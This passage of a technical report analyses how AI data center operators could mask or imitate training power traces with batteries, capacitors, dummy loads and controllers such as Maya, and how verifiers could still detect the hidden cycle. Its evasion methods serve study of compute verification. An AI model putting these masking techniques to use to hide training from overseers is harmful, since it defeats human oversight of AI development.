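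For a large site, the computing capacity lost to a dummy load may matter more than the electricity bill. Ardestani and colleagues say that power supply now limits AI data centers more than chip supply does, and that unused power means lost computing capacity. The example facility still needs a 100 MW connection with a dummy load, but the same training needs only 91 MW with energy storage, which also avoids most of the waste. With storage, a 100 MW connection could therefore support about 10% more chips.

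### Why noise averages out and a rhythm doesn't

Covering the training cycle with random noise might use less energy than filling every dip, but an observer can average many readings. The noise raises some readings and lowers others, so averaging largely cancels it and leaves the signal that is present in all of them.

In a home, the observer can average out noise only while an appliance runs, but that may be long enough. If Egarter and colleagues' boiler used 10 kWh a day and its power changed independently every second, its fast fluctuations would have a standard deviation of roughly 300 W. Averaging over a minute would reduce that to about 40 W, far less than the vacuum cleaner's 1,200 W. The slower random changes in the boiler's average power would remain, so they matter more against an observer who averages.

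Some detectors already use this advantage by comparing an appliance's whole power pattern with the trace instead of looking for single steps. In *Shepherd*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues built one that found 70% of appliance activity even when a battery was masking it, but they didn't test it against boiler noise.

A training run repeats its pattern 86,400 times a day if each cycle lasts a second, so the observer can average for much longer. Suppose they fit a sine wave at the cycle's frequency to $N$ readings. If the noise is independent from reading to reading, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the fitted amplitude is

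$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}$$

The example facility's unmasked cycle contains a sine wave with an amplitude of about 15.5 MW. If the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 MW and the meter takes ten readings a second, the standard error of the estimated amplitude is 1.2 MW after one minute, so the amplitude is 13 times the standard error. To keep the amplitude within one standard error for a whole day, the operator would need noise with a standard deviation of about 10,000 MW, a hundred times the site's peak load.

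Nearly perfect filling can still leave a detectable signal. If the dummy work starts 5 milliseconds late in every cycle, a brief 30 MW notch remains, with a sine component of only 0.3 MW. Under the same 20 MW noise, the standard error falls to 0.15 MW after an hour and 0.03 MW after a day, when the sine component is ten times the standard error.

The difference also shows in a plot of the trace's strength at each frequency. Independent noise spreads over all frequencies, while a regular cycle forms a narrow peak. Jensen and colleagues analysed a training trace in which the largest dips came about every 22 seconds, producing a prominent peak near 1/22 of a cycle per second.

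These detection times assume that every cycle has exactly the same length. In Ko and Zhu's model, the length varies by about 10%. If each cycle varied independently, the dips would lose their regular timing within a few cycles and the peak would broaden. The observer could still compare the trace's strength around one cycle per second with that at neighbouring frequencies, but weak signals would take much longer to find. By a rough estimate, the notches would take about two months to stand out by three standard errors, instead of just over two hours. The unfilled cycle is so much stronger that it would still show within minutes.

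## The storage an AI data center needs at each time scale

Flattening the example facility's training cycle takes only 1.75 kWh of storage. Three of the four home batteries in Arzamasov and colleagues' comparison each hold more than that. But the storage has to absorb 21 MW, and the most powerful of those batteries can absorb only 5 kW. For longer interruptions, the power requirement stays in the tens of megawatts while the energy requirement rises above 100 MWh.

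### Sizing a store for a repeating cycle

Suppose a load alternates between two levels that differ by $\Delta P$ and spends a fraction $a$ of each period $T$ at the higher one. Its average then lies $a\,\Delta P$ above the lower level. In the high phase, the load exceeds the average by $(1-a)\,\Delta P$ for a time $aT$, and the store supplies the excess. In the low phase, the load falls short of the average by $a\,\Delta P$ for a time $(1-a)T$, and the store recharges. Both phases move the same amount of energy, so a lossless store needs a capacity of

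$$E=\Delta P\;a\,(1-a)\,T$$

and a power rating equal to the larger of $a\,\Delta P$ and $(1-a)\,\Delta P$.

This confirms the earlier figure of 6.3 MJ, or 1.75 kWh, for the training cycle. The details of the cycle don't change the result very much. Across the cycles in Ko and Zhu's model, a 30 MW swing needs between 0.9 and 4.1 kWh of storage.

A cycle that lasts ten times as long needs ten times the energy capacity but the same power rating. For a brief, rare dip, the capacity needed is close to the depth of the dip times its duration.

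| Change in the load | Energy capacity | Power rating | Time to fill at full power | Suitable store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cycle: 30 MW lower for 0.3 s in every second | 1.75 kWh | 21 MW | 0.3 s | Capacitors |
| Deep dip: 80 MW lower for 2 s in every 22 s | 40 kWh | 73 MW | 2 s | Supercapacitors or rack batteries |
| One-hour stop in training | 91 MWh | 91 MW | 1 h | Site battery |
| Daily swing of inference: 15 MW either way | 115 MWh | 15 MW | 7.6 h | Site battery |

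The deep dip recurs at the same interval as the largest dips in the trace Jensen and colleagues analysed. It is an 80% fall from 100 MW, and its length is an assumption.

A stop in training is harder to hide than a dip. To keep the meter at 91 MW for an hour while the load is zero, the store has to absorb 91 MWh, so it must be almost empty when the stop begins. Because failures come without warning, the operator would have to keep that much room free at all times. Releasing the energy evenly over the following week would lower the meter reading by about 0.5 MW. To hide the start of a run, by contrast, the store has to be full beforehand.

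Stopped chips still draw 20–25% of full power, according to Mughees and colleagues. That would reduce the storage needed for the one-hour stop to 66–71 MWh.

### The daily swing of inference

The load in the last row of the table varies smoothly, so the two-level formula doesn't apply. If power follows a sine wave with amplitude $A$, the store has to supply the area under half a wave:

$$E=\frac{A\,T}{\pi}=\frac{15\ \text{MW}\times 24\ \text{h}}{\pi}\approx 115\ \text{MWh}$$

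The same store could also do the reverse and give a flat load this daily swing.

The 15 MW amplitude is an assumption, and few measurements exist to check it against. None of the public datasets that Mughees and colleagues list is a metered daily profile of an inference site. The logs from commercial services record requests but not power use. The power measurements cover individual machines, benchmark runs and a research computing center.

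The closest substitute is Vercellino and colleagues' simulated site. If all the variation in its power followed a daily sine wave, a site averaging 50 MW would need 108 to 151 MWh of storage. This probably overstates the storage needed for daily variation, since some of the variation is weekly or seasonal.

Slow changes take a surprising amount of storage even when they are small. If the example facility averaged 5 MW less at weekends than on weekdays, flattening that difference alone would take

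$$5\ \text{MW}\times\tfrac57\times\tfrac27\times 168\ \text{h}\approx 171\ \text{MWh}$$

which is half as much again as the daily swing needs.

### Capacitors in the power supply

In *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026) match storage to time scale much as the table does. They assign changes within milliseconds to capacitors on the chip and changes lasting up to seconds to batteries and supercapacitors in the rack. Uninterruptible power supplies come next, and site batteries cover minutes to hours.

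NVIDIA puts its capacitors in the rack's power supplies. In the GB300 generation, they store 65 joules per chip and take up about half of the power supply's volume. Jensen and colleagues cite a power draw of 120 kW for a rack of 72 chips of the previous generation. With the same draw per rack, a 100 MW site would have roughly 60,000 chips, and its capacitors would hold 3.9 MJ, about 60% of what the training cycle needs. They would be full 0.19 seconds into each low phase, and the meter would show the drop in power for the last tenth of a second.

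According to Mughees and colleagues, a buffer holding energy $E$ can absorb a power change $\Delta P$ for about $E/\Delta P$. If a chip's share of rack power drops by 80%, or 1.3 kW, a 65-joule buffer can absorb the change for about 50 milliseconds. This is close to the figure from Jensen and colleagues, who say that the GB300's capacitors handle changes of up to 60 milliseconds.

NVIDIA measured a 30% reduction in peak grid demand while training a language model on a rack with the new power supplies. Storage can't lower peak demand below average demand, so the rack's load must have averaged 70% of its peak or less. The example facility averages 91% of its peak, so storage could lower its peak by at most 9%.

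Most data centers already have much more storage than this in their uninterruptible power supplies. Five minutes of backup for 100 MW is 8.3 MWh, about 200 times what the deep dips need. But these batteries are not meant for sustained, repeated smoothing, as Lyu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing*.

### Why grid operators limit power swings

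Operators have reasons to install storage other than hiding. Generators can follow changes in demand only at a limited rate, and a load that swings regularly can make parts of the grid resonate. Choukse and colleagues describe three frequency ranges: long transmission lines between strong parts of the grid resonate below 1 Hz (one cycle per second), neighbouring generators swing against each other at about 1 to 2.5 Hz, and turbine shafts twist at roughly 7 Hz and above. Training cycles fall mostly in the two lower ranges.

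Choukse and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues both cite a January 2019 oscillation in the eastern United States as an example of the danger, but their accounts differ. Jensen and colleagues say an oscillating load damaged generators hundreds of miles away. Choukse and colleagues, whose account is more specific, attribute the event to an unstable generating unit in Florida, with swings of about 200 MW, and say it caused no serious disruption. A large training site could produce swings of a similar size.

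A utility can limit how fast a site's power rises or falls, how much it fluctuates over a short time, and how strong the fluctuation is at each frequency. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1–20 Hz as an example of a frequency range a utility might restrict.

Limits on how fast a data center may change its power draw vary widely. Jensen and colleagues designed for a limit of 10% of rated power per second, which is 600 MW a minute for a 100 MW site. In June 2026, Alberta's grid operator announced that it may hold data centers to 10 MW a minute, according to *Inference as Flexibility* (Liang, 2026).

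If training at the example facility stopped suddenly under the Alberta limit, the metered power would take nine minutes to fall from 91 MW to zero, and the storage would absorb 6.9 MWh meanwhile. Keeping the metered power at 91 MW for an hour after the stop would take 91 MWh. Even 6.9 MWh is thousands of times what the training cycle needs. Choukse and colleagues therefore doubt that storage for such rare events is worthwhile, and propose having the chips burn power instead.

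Liang simulated a 150 MW site with 52.5 MW of training under the same limit. A battery had to supply up to 29 MW and 0.487 MWh when training started. These figures are modest because only part of the load changed, and that part did not rise instantly. Temporarily slowing the site's inference cut the battery energy needed by 71%, but the site generated about a fifth less text over the simulation.

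Federal rules in North America have so far concentrated on other risks. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert about computing loads that recipients had to answer by August 3. According to Mughees and colleagues, NERC named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force oscillations onto the grid. The alert calls for better models, studies and instruments. NERC's draft binding standard covers modelling, verification and whether sites stay connected during disturbances. Texas has had its own rules on staying connected since August 1.

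Limits on the oscillations themselves come mainly from local connection requirements. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) reports that NERC suggests basing these limits on how well a site damps its oscillations, or on a maximum amplitude that may depend on frequency. Ireland requires large energy users to have on-site generation or storage as a condition of connecting, so a battery at a data center is not in itself evidence that the operator is hiding something.

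### EasyRider, a battery for each rack

EasyRider, which Jensen and colleagues built at Stanford, is designed to keep any training job's power draw within such limits without changing the job's software. A passive filter of coils and capacitors removes fluctuations faster than about 4 Hz. A lithium iron phosphate battery handles the slower ones, and a voltage regulator keeps the supply to the rack steady.

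If $X$ is the rack's load and $Y$ is the power it draws from the grid, the battery makes $Y$ follow

$$\frac{dY}{dt}=\beta\,(X-Y)$$

where $\beta$ is the permitted rate of change, here 0.1 per second. Grid power moves towards the load at a speed proportional to the remaining gap. After a sudden drop, 5% of the gap is left after 30 seconds. Sensors and circuits do this directly, because rack software can take up to a second to notice a change.

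Jensen and colleagues also calculated how large the battery must be. If power can fall by a fraction $\epsilon$ of its rated value $P$, the battery must handle a power of $\epsilon P$ and absorb an energy of $\epsilon P/\beta$. For an 80% fall at the example facility, that is 80 MW and 800 MJ (222 kWh). Keeping the battery between 40% and 60% charge to slow its ageing requires five times that capacity, about 1.1 MWh.

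No ordinary battery of that size could deliver 80 MW. The prototype's battery takes at least 25 minutes to discharge fully, a maximum rate of 2.4 times its capacity per hour, or 2.4C. At that rate, delivering 80 MW requires a 33 MWh battery, and the fall would use less than 1% of its capacity. The prototype also uses less than 1% of its battery's capacity.

The prototype is rated for 10 kW. Jensen and colleagues tested it with a scaled-down version of Choukse and colleagues' production trace and by training a small language model on an old two-chip server. Grid power never changed by more than 10% of the rating per second, and fluctuations above 2 Hz stayed below the limit the team had set. Without correction, small errors raised the battery's charge to 62% within a few hours. Software that made a small adjustment every five seconds brought the charge back to 50% in about 20 minutes.

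On the two-chip server, EasyRider used 19% less energy than software that smoothed the same job's power draw by burning extra power. The saving would probably be different at a large site. Much of it came from avoiding the software's warm-up, which would matter little in a run lasting months. The two chips also never had to wait for network communication, so the server's power dipped only when it saved checkpoints.

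Projected battery life depends heavily on the load. With a trace measured on H100 chips, the average current was only 0.05C, and an ageing model predicted that the battery would take about 60 years to lose a fifth of its capacity. With deeper and more frequent swings, the average current was 0.26C and the model predicted about ten years. The example facility would be near the ten-year end. Its training cycle moves 6.3 MJ into the battery and 6.3 MJ out every second, so a 42 MWh battery, which could supply the whole site at 2.4C, would run at an average of about 0.3C.

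The parts cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt, and Jensen and colleagues expect mass production to lower that. They estimate that, at the same cost per watt, the parts for a GB200 rack would cost less than 1.25% of the rack's price. They prefer putting a unit in each rack to using a single site battery because the operator can add units as the site grows and the filtering also benefits equipment inside the building. If a unit fails, only one rack goes unfiltered. At the example facility, which would have about 830 such racks, 13 units would have to fail to add 0.25 MW to the one-second component at the meter.

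### One battery for the whole site

A site battery sits close to the meter and must counteract the combined swings of all the racks. Lyu and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory simulated a 300 MW battery at a site whose load swung by 375 MW. The battery measures the current the computers draw and injects the opposite of any fluctuations in that current.

The swings disappeared when the measurement had no delay. An uncorrected delay of about 10 milliseconds made the method fail, because alternating current completes more than half a cycle in that time. Lyu and colleagues then added a predictor to compensate, which cut the swing at the grid connection by 87.5%, to 47 MW. The reduction was smaller for a workload that fluctuated mainly around 5 Hz, from 146 to 45 MW.

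In the first case, the battery also increased fluctuations between 10 and 30 Hz by about a quarter and those between 30 and 60 Hz almost tenfold. Neither increase matters much to the grid, because the load has little power at these frequencies. But both are signs of the battery, and a meter that sampled fast enough would record them.

Measured results from real sites are harder to find. Lyu and colleagues mention one manufacturer's installation that reduced power variation by 70%.

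A simulation by You, Lou and Yang combined a site battery with supercapacitors. The battery handled slow changes in power, which involve more energy, and the supercapacitors handled fast ones, which would strain a battery. A controller corrected this split using short-term predictions. In the simulated grid, the largest frequency swing at any generator fell from 15.1 to 1.3 millihertz.

### What smoothing leaves in the meter trace

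EasyRider's battery acts as a filter with a cutoff frequency of $\beta/2\pi$, or about 0.016 Hz. Well above the cutoff, it reduces a fluctuation in proportion to its frequency. The example facility's one-second component has an amplitude of about 15.5 MW, and the filter reduces it to

$$15.5\ \text{MW}\times\frac{0.016}{1}\approx 0.25\ \text{MW}$$

The passive filter doesn't help here, since it only works above 4 Hz. At the meter, the training cycle becomes a sawtooth about 0.6 MW high.

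Slower changes come through much more strongly. The table applies the equation for $Y$ to the whole facility, where the limit of 10% per second equals 10 MW per second.

| Change in the load | Swing of the load | Swing at the meter | Fastest change at the meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cycle | 30 MW | 0.6 MW | 2.1 MW/s |
| Deep dip every 22 s | 80 MW | 14 MW | 7.8 MW/s |
| One-hour stop | 91 MW | 91 MW | 9.1 MW/s |
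| Daily swing of inference | 30 MW | 30 MW | 0.001 MW/s |

All four stay within the limit, but anyone looking at the trace would see a 14 MW dip every 22 seconds and would notice the stop within half a minute. Some limits don't restrict the training cycle at all. Liang tested compliance by comparing each power reading with the one 60 seconds earlier. A cycle of exactly one second is at the same point in both readings, so it would pass without any filter.

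Smoothing of this kind also preserves the information in the load. Rearranging the equation gives

$$X=Y+\frac{1}{\beta}\frac{dY}{dt}$$

so an observer who knows $\beta$ can calculate the load from the meter reading and its slope. If the meter reads 91 MW and is rising by 0.9 MW per second, the load is 91 + 9 = 100 MW. Measurement errors limit how well this works. With ten readings a second, an error of 0.1 MW in each makes a single estimate of the load uncertain by about 14 MW, but a training run repeats the pattern often enough to average this out.

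An observer could detect even the 0.25 MW component after a day of measurements if every cycle had exactly the same length. With the 20 MW of random noise assumed for the late-starting dummy load, the component would by then be eight times its standard error.

Cutting $\beta$ to a tenth of its value would reduce the one-second component of the ripple to 0.025 MW and raise the energy requirement from 222 kWh to 2.2 MWh, which a 33 MWh battery could supply. The accuracy and speed of the controls are therefore a bigger obstacle to hiding the fast cycle than energy capacity. If a storage system cancelled the training cycle perfectly but 10 milliseconds late, a one-second component of about 1 MW would remain, four times what EasyRider's filter leaves.

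In *AI Data Center Duty Cycle Development*, Crawford, Hunyh and colleagues (2026) set the stricter aim of constant grid power. No public data existed on how rack batteries operate, so they used three published load profiles to calculate what a battery would have to do to meet that aim. When a task ends, the battery absorbs the surplus power until it reaches its charge limit, after which grid power has to drop.

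### What the storage costs

The average price of stationary battery packs rose 23% to $89 per kWh in 2026 after years of decline, according to a December survey by the research firm BloombergNEF, reported by 陆 (2026) in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*, attributes the rise in battery prices to strong demand for storage and to trade disruptions. BloombergNEF expects average pack prices to fall again in 2027.

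The newest price for complete installed systems, which include more than the battery pack, is BloombergNEF's 2025 average of $117 per kWh, reported in Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025). Pack prices have risen by about $17 per kWh, so a complete system would now cost about $134 per kWh if nothing else changed.

If the cost depended only on energy capacity, storage for the training cycle would cost $235. The table instead assumes that batteries can charge and discharge at no more than 2.4C, the rate at which EasyRider's batteries can discharge.

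| Change to flatten | Energy needed | Battery to buy | Cost at $134 per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cycle | 1.75 kWh | 8.8 MWh | $1.2 million |
| Deep dip every 22 s | 40 kWh | 30 MWh | $4.1 million |
| One-hour stop | 91 MWh | 91 MWh | $12 million |
| Daily swing of inference | 115 MWh | 115 MWh | $15 million |

The energy requirement grows by a factor of about 65,000 from the first row to the last, but the cost grows only by a factor of 13. The first two costs are probably too low, because average system prices reflect batteries that discharge over hours, and faster ones need more power electronics per kilowatt-hour. Flattening the training cycle would also put an 8.8 MWh battery through the equivalent of 17 full charges a day, which would shorten its life. Capacitors or a larger battery make more sense there.

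EasyRider's parts cost $0.35 per watt, which gives a higher estimate of $35 million to equip all 100 MW, though this would include filters and regulators as well as an oversized battery.

Storage systems in China cost about a third as much as those in the United States in 2025, according to a BloombergNEF analyst whom 陆 quotes. An American site could therefore pay much more than the global average.

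Storage for the training cycle costs little to run. If it loses 10% of the energy that passes through it, the loss is 0.63 MW, or about $276,000 a year at $50 per MWh. Filling the dips with a dummy load would use 9 MW.

The daily swing is more expensive to mask. BloombergNEF put the benchmark cost of a four-hour battery project at $78 per MWh in 2025. At that rate, 115 MWh a day would cost $3.3 million a year, about 15% of the inference site's electricity bill at $50 per MWh. This is only a rough estimate, because the storage would take longer than four hours to discharge.

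All of these costs are small compared with the price of the computers. Jensen and colleagues cite an estimate of $3.7 million for a GB200 rack, so the facility's 830 racks would cost about $3.1 billion. The battery for the daily swing would add 0.5% to that, and EasyRider units for every rack would add just over 1%.

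## Making one workload look like another

Storage costing about 1% as much as its computers would let the example facility draw a constant 91 MW while training. Imitation, unlike flattening, has to reproduce the power trace of a particular other workload, the target. A constant draw would therefore disguise the training only if the operator has declared a workload that normally draws constant power.

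At hourly resolution, training power looks nearly flat. Mughees and colleagues compare training to a large, fairly steady industrial load, while inference power rises and falls with user demand through the day and week and reacts to events. In Vercellino and colleagues' simulated inference site, peak power over the year was 1.21 to 2.04 times the average, with the lowest ratio at the busiest setting. A flat trace has a ratio of 1, so it looks like training in hourly readings.

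Not all inference follows user demand, though. Bulk jobs, such as testing a model on a large set of questions, have no users waiting for results, and Kimpson and colleagues note that they may even have a cycle like that of training. A verifier therefore needs a more specific declaration than "inference" to know what power trace to expect.

### When a store can turn one load into another

Let $X_t$ be the real load and $W_t$ the target. A store can make the meter show the target if three conditions hold:

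1. Over a long period, the target's average equals the load's average plus the store's losses.
2. The difference $|W_t-X_t|$ never exceeds the power rating $P$.
3. The running total of the difference, $\sum_{s\le t}(W_s-X_s)\,\Delta t$, stays within a range no wider than the energy capacity $E$, and the store starts with enough energy to cover the lowest point.

Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor (2020), in *Privacy-cost trade-offs in smart electricity metering systems*, express the limits on power and capacity as a range of possible meter readings. If the store holds $B_t$ at the start of a step, the reading $Y_t$ must satisfy

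$$X_t-\min\left(P,\frac{B_t}{\Delta t}\right)\le Y_t\le X_t+\min\left(P,\frac{E-B_t}{\Delta t}\right)$$

This version ignores losses. The target has to fall inside the range at every step.

Over a short period, the averages don't have to match exactly, because the store can end up fuller or emptier than it began. A 115 MWh store, enough to flatten the example facility's daily swing, allows a difference of up to 4.8 MW over a day but only 0.16 MW over 30 days.

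Suppose the operator wants the facility's inference load to look as if its users lived six time zones further west. The real and imitated power traces both average 50 MW and swing 15 MW either way over each day. The difference between them is also a daily wave, with an amplitude of 21 MW. A lossless store therefore needs a power rating of 21 MW and a capacity of 162 MWh. If 10% of the energy passing through the store is lost, the average meter reading rises by 0.7 MW.

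A lossless store that can make one workload look like a second can also make the second look like the first if it charges and discharges equally fast, because swapping load and target only reverses the sign of the difference between them. Training and inference aren't interchangeable in this way because their average power draws differ.

### Raising apparent power and lowering it

A dummy load can make inference look like training without any storage. At the example facility, inference never draws more than 65 MW and training never draws less than 70 MW, so the dummy load can make up the difference at every moment. It would draw between 5 and 65 MW, with an average of 41 MW. Over a year it would use about 359 GWh, which costs $18 million at $50 per MWh and raises the inference site's electricity bill by 82%.

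An operator hiding from a training detector has no reason to make another workload look like training, but a company might do so to keep competitors from seeing how few customers it has. A careful imitation would need both the irregular rhythm of Ko and Zhu's model and the slower drift that Kimpson and colleagues added to it. Every training step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheated chip or a congested link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours.

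A crude imitation of training may be enough to fool a detector. Kimpson and colleagues made simulated inference power rise and fall by 50% in a square wave that repeated 0.9 times a second. All three of their classifiers labelled at least 97% of these traces as training.

Storage alone can't make training look like the facility's inference. The 41 MW surplus would empty a full 115 MWh battery in 2.8 hours. Covering a 90-day run would take 89 GWh of storage, which at $134 per kWh costs about $12 billion, almost four times as much as the computers. The operator would also have to charge the battery through the same meter beforehand, so the surplus would show up before the run instead of during it.

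The operator has to either draw the energy from a supply the observer can't see or train more slowly. If the operator trains on 55% of the chips and switches off the rest, the load averages 50 MW and a 90-day run takes about 164 days. If all the chips instead alternate between training and idling at 20–25% of full power, the run takes 213 to 238 days.

Lower clock speeds could reduce the delay. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that an operation's switching energy depends on the square of the chip's voltage, not directly on its speed. Slower chips can usually run at a lower voltage, and cutting the voltage by 10% saves 19% of the switching energy. Training at 50 MW could therefore complete more than 55% of the usual work per day.

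All of this assumes that the operator has declared an inference load averaging 50 MW. Declaring a higher average would shrink the gap, though the grid connection limits how high that average can be. With a peak-to-average ratio of 1.21, the lowest in Vercellino and colleagues' simulations, inference behind a 100 MW connection can average at most 83 MW, which is 9% less than full-scale training uses. The verifier can therefore rely on the 41 MW gap only if it has independent reason to believe that the site's customers need 50 MW and not 83.

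### Who pays for a common target

An operator that alternates between training and inference may only want to hide which one it is running at a given time. Both workloads then need to show the same power trace, for example a constant 91 MW.

| Real load | Trace at the meter | Storage needed | Average dummy load | Yearly energy cost of the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Training cycle | None | 41 MW | $18 million |
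| Inference | Constant 91 MW | None | 41 MW | $18 million |
| Training | Constant 91 MW | 1.75 kWh, rated at 21 MW | None | $0.3 million (storage losses) |
| Training | Inference averaging 50 MW | No store is enough | None | Not possible at full speed |

Almost all the masking energy is used during inference, because inference draws less power on average. A site that trains for three months a year and serves users for nine would burn 269 GWh on masking, worth about $13 million. A lower target would save money, but the operator would have to slow training or power part of it from another supply.

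### Following a target at the lowest cost

A store can also save money by charging when electricity is cheap, which may conflict with following the target. Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor's controller balances the two by minimising

$$\alpha\sum_t (Y_t-W_t)^2+(1-\alpha)\sum_t c_t\,Y_t$$

where $c_t$ is the price. With $\alpha=1$ only the distance from the target counts, and with $\alpha=0$ only the cost.

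In one small example, the battery holds 4 units, starts empty and can charge or discharge by 2 units per step. The target is a constant level, which the controller chooses again at each step using the information it has about the next two steps.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Load | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Reading, cost only | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
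| Reading, distance only | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.88 | 3.81 |

Without the battery, the electricity costs 64. The cost-only rule reduces this to 50, and the distance-only rule to 56.6, with almost 2 units left in the battery at the end. Here even the most private setting saves money, because the load happens to be highest when electricity is expensive.

Giaconi and colleagues simulated two weeks in a British home with a 13.5 kWh battery and a tariff ranging from 5 to 25 pence per kWh. With the load known two hours ahead, the battery suppressed many of the peaks, but slow changes remained visible. Longer forecasts made the trace flatter, while a longer record of past consumption helped less. When the only goal was to keep the grid load close to its target, recalculating the plan every hour worked almost as well as recalculating it every ten minutes.

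Giaconi and colleagues also tried a target made by removing the fast fluctuations from the home's own load. A battery can follow such a target more closely, but the target reveals the home's daily pattern. Imitating another workload requires a target that comes from that workload and doesn't depend on the home's real load. The same formula can be used with such a target, although they didn't test this.

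Squared distance is also a poor predictor of whether an imitation will succeed. The example facility's training cycle has a mean squared distance of 189 MW² from a constant 91 MW. The filter in Jensen and colleagues' rack battery system would reduce that to about 0.03 MW², but an observer could still detect the remaining ripple after a day of observation if every cycle had the same length.

### Maya, a controller for computers

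*Maya* (Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2021) presents software that makes a computer's power consumption follow an artificial target. The software can adjust the processor's clock speed and voltage, force the processor to idle part of the time, or run a "balloon" program whose only purpose is to use power.

Every 20 milliseconds, Maya compares the measured power with the target. A rule that simply corrected the latest error would keep missing, because the application's own power would have changed in the meantime. Maya's controller therefore also keeps a state $s$ that summarises past errors:

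$$s_{T+1}=A s_T+B e_T,\qquad u_T=C s_T+D e_T$$

Here $e_T$ is the current error and $u_T$ the new settings. The designers derived the matrices $A$ to $D$ from a model of how the computer's power responded to different settings while it ran four sample programs.

The target power is a sine wave plus random noise. Its average, amplitude, frequency and noise level change at random intervals of 0.12 to 2.4 seconds. This gives the trace false phases and rhythms, which can mask those of the real program.

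Pothukuchi and colleagues tested the method on three ordinary computers. Their attacker knew about the defence and trained a neural network on masked traces, a tougher test than those used for most of the household schemes. The table gives the share of traces the network identified correctly.

| What the attacker tried to identify | Guessing | Random settings | Constant target | Changing target |
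|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 11 programs was running | 9% | 94% | 62% | 14% |
| Which of 4 videos the computer was encoding | 25% | 72% | 90% | 24% |
| Which of 7 web pages the user visited | 14% | 51% | 40% | 10% |

Random settings failed because they left the program's own pattern in the power profile. The constant target failed because the controller reacts only after power has changed, and the resulting small errors stand out against a flat profile. It even made the videos easier to identify than random settings did. A varying target can hide errors of the same size, which is one advantage of imitation over flattening.

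Maya can lower power without a battery because it slows the real work. With the changing target, programs drew 29% less power but took 47% longer, so they used about the same total energy. With the constant target, they drew 11% less power but took 124% longer, using roughly twice the energy. A 47% slowdown would add 42 days to a 90-day training run.

Maya's target doesn't imitate any real program, so an observer might well notice that Maya is running. In principle, the controller could instead follow another program's recorded power profile, but these tests don't show whether an observer could tell the imitation from the real program.

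### Copying the texture of inference

An imitation of inference has to include its small, random fluctuations in power. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) traces these to how a server handles requests. The server's power closely follows the number of requests in progress. A chip draws 80–90% of its rated power while processing a new prompt and 40–60% while generating the answer. Modern software does both at once for different users, so the server's power moves through many levels in between.

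They used this to generate artificial traces in four steps:

1. Sort the measured power of each combination of chip, model and setup into 8 to 12 typical levels.
2. Train a neural network to predict the level from the number of active requests and the latest change in that number.
3. Simulate new requests and draw a power value for the predicted level every quarter of a second.
4. Add up the servers to get the power of a rack or a whole site.

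For most setups, the median error in total energy was below 5%. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their parts, needed extra care because their power tends to stay high or low for a while even when the number of requests is constant. An operator who simply added noise drawn independently at each step would destroy that pattern.

With a generator like this, an operator could create a new target every day instead of repeating recorded ones. A verifier could use the same generator to learn what traces from honest operators look like. Wang and colleagues have also published raw power measurements of inference, which either side could use.

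At a large site, random variation in total power is small because the fluctuations of separate servers largely cancel. The example facility would have about 60,000 chips, or 7,500 servers with eight chips each. If each server's power varied independently by 40% of its average, the site's total would vary by only 0.23 MW. An energy store could easily add that much variation, but removing the training cycle accurately enough is harder. Even if training slowed to an average of 50 MW, cancelling its cycle 10 milliseconds late would leave a one-second ripple with an amplitude of about 0.5 MW, more than twice the random variation meant to hide it.

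Kimpson and colleagues simulated inference on a single serving system with very large fluctuations. An imitation of that load would have much more noise to hide in. Changes in demand that affect all the servers at once don't cancel out, but most are too slow to mask a one-second cycle.

### Copying the daily rhythm

The operator can produce the daily swing without a site battery by training faster by day and slower at night, but that leaves chips unused for part of each day.

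Unplanned events are harder to copy than the regular rhythm. If a popular new product raises demand at every genuine inference site, the imitating site may have to draw an extra 10 MW for six hours. A dummy load can burn the required 60 MWh for about $3,000. Lowering the apparent power is again more difficult. If demand drops by 10 MW for six hours, the operator needs 60 MWh in the battery or has to pause part of the training. The battery may already be low, because it also has to supply the daily swing.

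The operator also has to know about the event in time to imitate its effect. A change in the price or quality of a rival's service might shift demand within minutes, and an imitation based on last month's traffic would not include that shift.

### When the observer knows customer demand

A verifier who knows when customers actually sent their requests doesn't have to rely on typical patterns. Wilkins and colleagues' method turns a schedule of requests into an expected power trace, which the verifier could compare with the meter readings hour by hour.

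Suppose demand makes a genuine site's power deviate from its usual daily pattern by about 2 MW in a typical hour. An imitation could have deviations of the right size, but they would come at the wrong times. Over 24 independent hours, the correlation between predicted and measured deviations would be close to 1 at the genuine site if the prediction were accurate. At the imitation, it would usually be within 0.2 of zero. At a 50 MW site, a 5% prediction error would be 2.5 MW, which is larger than the typical deviation. Errors of that size could make the two sites harder to tell apart if they changed from hour to hour, but not if they were constant.

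Outside knowledge weakens household privacy schemes too. In their survey, Giaconi and colleagues describe an attacker who knows whether someone is at home and can use that to estimate the person's consumption from a neighbourhood total.

An operator could respond by building the target power profile from the real requests. If the site also processes those requests, the trace can be correct in every detail even though some of the energy goes into other work. The verifier then has to estimate how much other computation could fit within the energy attributed to the declared work.

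Kimpson and colleagues calculated an upper limit, $\beta$, expressed as a fraction of what the machine could compute in the same period. The energy an operation needs depends on the data, the number format and the voltage, among other things. A verifier has to accept any total that honest work could produce, so the operator can do the declared work cheaply and spend the difference on hidden work. Leaving aside uncertainty about cooling and idle power, the limit is

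$$\beta=\min\left(\frac{h\,(r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}})}{r_{\text{hidden}}},\ \gamma(1-h)\right)$$

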